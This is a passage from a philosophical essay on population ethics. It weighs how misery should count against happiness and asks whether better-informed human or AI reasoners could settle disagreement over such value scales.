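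Whether pain and pleasure have equal weight depends on the unit. As the comparison of the happiest and the most miserable brains showed, equal weight per unit of intensity can mean unequal weight per particle. We can't treat either as the default until we have chosen what to measure. Impartiality doesn't justify equal weights either. It requires that swapping Ann's welfare with Ben's leave the world equally good, but that is a requirement to treat people equally, not pain and pleasure.

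Complete ignorance doesn't lead to equal weights either. Suppose we think misery is equally likely to count ten times as much as happiness or a tenth as much. If happiness is the unit, misery has an average weight of (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05, but if misery is the unit, happiness has an average weight of 5.05. Taking the geometric mean would give a weight of 1, but we would need a reason to use that mean.

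Subtracting pains from pleasures is also an assumption, and some of the philosophers whom Vinding discusses reject it.

There is a better case for a linear scale, on which value rises in proportion to the number of happy people. Each new happy person enjoys life as much as the last, so anyone who says that later people add less value should explain why. A linear scale is also simple, which prevents theorists from adjusting its shape to fit each new intuition. But scientists prefer simple curves partly because such curves have predicted new observations well, and nobody can observe the value of a galaxy full of people to check a scale's predictions.

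Our confidence in the straight line also comes from cases involving few people. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is nearly exact at ordinary speeds and fails near the speed of light. If the value of *x* lives is *x*/(*x* + 10<sup>20</sup>), then two million lives are worth twice as much as one million to within about one part in 10<sup>14</sup>. No judgement about a million people could distinguish this curve from a straight line. So agreement about ordinary cases isn't evidence for either for populations the size of Vast's or larger.

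### When there is no fact to find

Even if every defence of a scale contains a judgement and there are no facts about value, Knutsson does not think that any number will do, because judgements can still be more or less informed and coherent. He compares Smart's method of considering each outcome as a whole with Tomasik's method of making up numbers and doing the sums. If there are no true amounts, neither method can be more accurate, but Tomasik's is more transparent and can lead to conclusions that surprise the person who chose the numbers.

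Suppose Chloe counts a miserable life as 2,000 times as bad as a happy life is good, and also feels sure that Small is better than Empty. She can't keep both opinions if only welfare counts, because Small has only 999 happy lives for each miserable one. She can lower the weight, change her mind about Small, or decide that something other than welfare makes Small worth having. Each option would make her views consistent, so consistency alone can't settle the choice. Another person could consistently use a weight of 3, and a third could use 3,000. Knutsson therefore asks people to say whether their numbers count noticeable increments or express their own values.

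Moral realists and anti-realists interpret the remaining disagreement differently. A realist thinks that if one person answers 3 and another answers 3,000 when comparing the same pain and pleasure, at least one of them is wrong. Persistent disagreement may mean the question is too hard for us, or that someone is biased. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that our best philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. A realist has reason to be less confident when an equally careful person disagrees.

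An error theorist would say both claims are false. A simple subjectivist would say each person is reporting a preference, and both may be right about their own preferences. More sophisticated subjectivists hold that the right rate for me is the one I would accept after ideal reflection, so I can be mistaken about my own values. But they have little reason to expect your ideal reflection to lead to the same rate as mine, so they have little reason to treat your different number as evidence that I am mistaken.

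Disagreement alone can't show whether realism or anti-realism is right, since realists expect it on hard questions and anti-realists expect it wherever people start from different values. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because it can come from pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president had a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government. Agreement among human beings, aliens and AI systems that had started from very different values would be much stronger evidence.

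### Asking better reasoners

Some parts of the scale might be matters of fact, such as whether a digital mind feels anything between its processing steps, or how many noticeable increments lie between comfort and agony. A reasoner who knew enough could answer these questions, and people who trusted the reasoner could accept the answers whatever their values. The same would be true of the exchange rate between pain and pleasure if it were a matter of fact. But if it is a matter of value, knowing more would settle it only if well-informed reasoners also came to share values.

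Forethought gives some reasons for hope. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes or from errors in reasoning that people would admit if shown them, and advanced AI could correct both. It will also very likely become better than any human at ethical reasoning. Each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, starting from different assumptions and lasting the equivalent of millions of years.

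But more reflection could also lead people to disagree more. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Forethought thinks that today's moral agreement may be like the walkers' closeness after 10 metres. People with very different values can all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. As technology makes it possible to pursue a particular value to the extreme, they will want increasingly different things.

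Ethics also has many "free parameters", such as how to trade different goods against each other and the exact form of any function that levels off. Forethought sees no reason why people who start with different intuitions should reach the same answers if there is no moral truth to guide them. To reach the same answers, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences are best. The process of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give simplicity compared with intuitions about cases. Someone who gives simplicity a lot of weight may end up with the total view, and someone who trusts intuitions about copies may end up with the Saturation View, without either making a mistake.

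Forethought considers agreement more likely if moral realism is true, but expects most people to find the truth strange. They might learn the correct exchange rate and not care. Or, if believing a moral claim always motivates people to some extent, they might prefer not to learn it. Many would probably choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers.

How much agreement we need depends on the question. People who add value linearly can agree that Small and Vast are better than Empty without agreeing on a weight for misery, as long as all their weights are below 999. But comparing Small with Vast on a view with ceilings requires a particular curve, and Forethought doubts that people will agree on parameters such as the curve's form.

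Some of this reasoning already involves AI. The Cosmos Institute essay reports that MacAskill lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the collaborators on the Saturation View. However, there is some evidence against assuming that capability alone brings agreement on values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most major providers a survey based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that people's moral judgements rest on several distinct foundations. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. These results are only weak evidence about where ideal reasoners would end up, because Kirgis measured survey answers rather than the results of long reflection, and developers train their models differently.

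We would also need some way to tell which reasoners to trust. In mathematics, we can check a proof, and in science, we can compare predictions with what happens. We can check the facts and consistency behind an AI's claim that misery counts 40 times as much as happiness, but we have no independent record of correct exchange rates to compare it with. If its developers reward it for rates that sound reasonable to them, they build their own scale into its training, and we would likewise be relying on our own scale if we chose between AI systems by which rate seems right.

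An AI could instead give us arguments and let us judge them. This is more promising because people sometimes change their values when they hear a consideration they had missed. But an argument that would convince us after a million years of thought may not convince us in an afternoon. Forethought compares persuading us to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

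People who disagree about the scale can sometimes agree on what to do. In one of Forethought's examples, most people think a common-sense utopia achieves nearly everything worth having, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could fill the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to the minority, and both groups would consider the result close to the best possible. Such a deal is much harder to reach with someone who believes that no happiness makes up for misery, because they would count miserable lives in any galaxy as a loss, whoever owned it.
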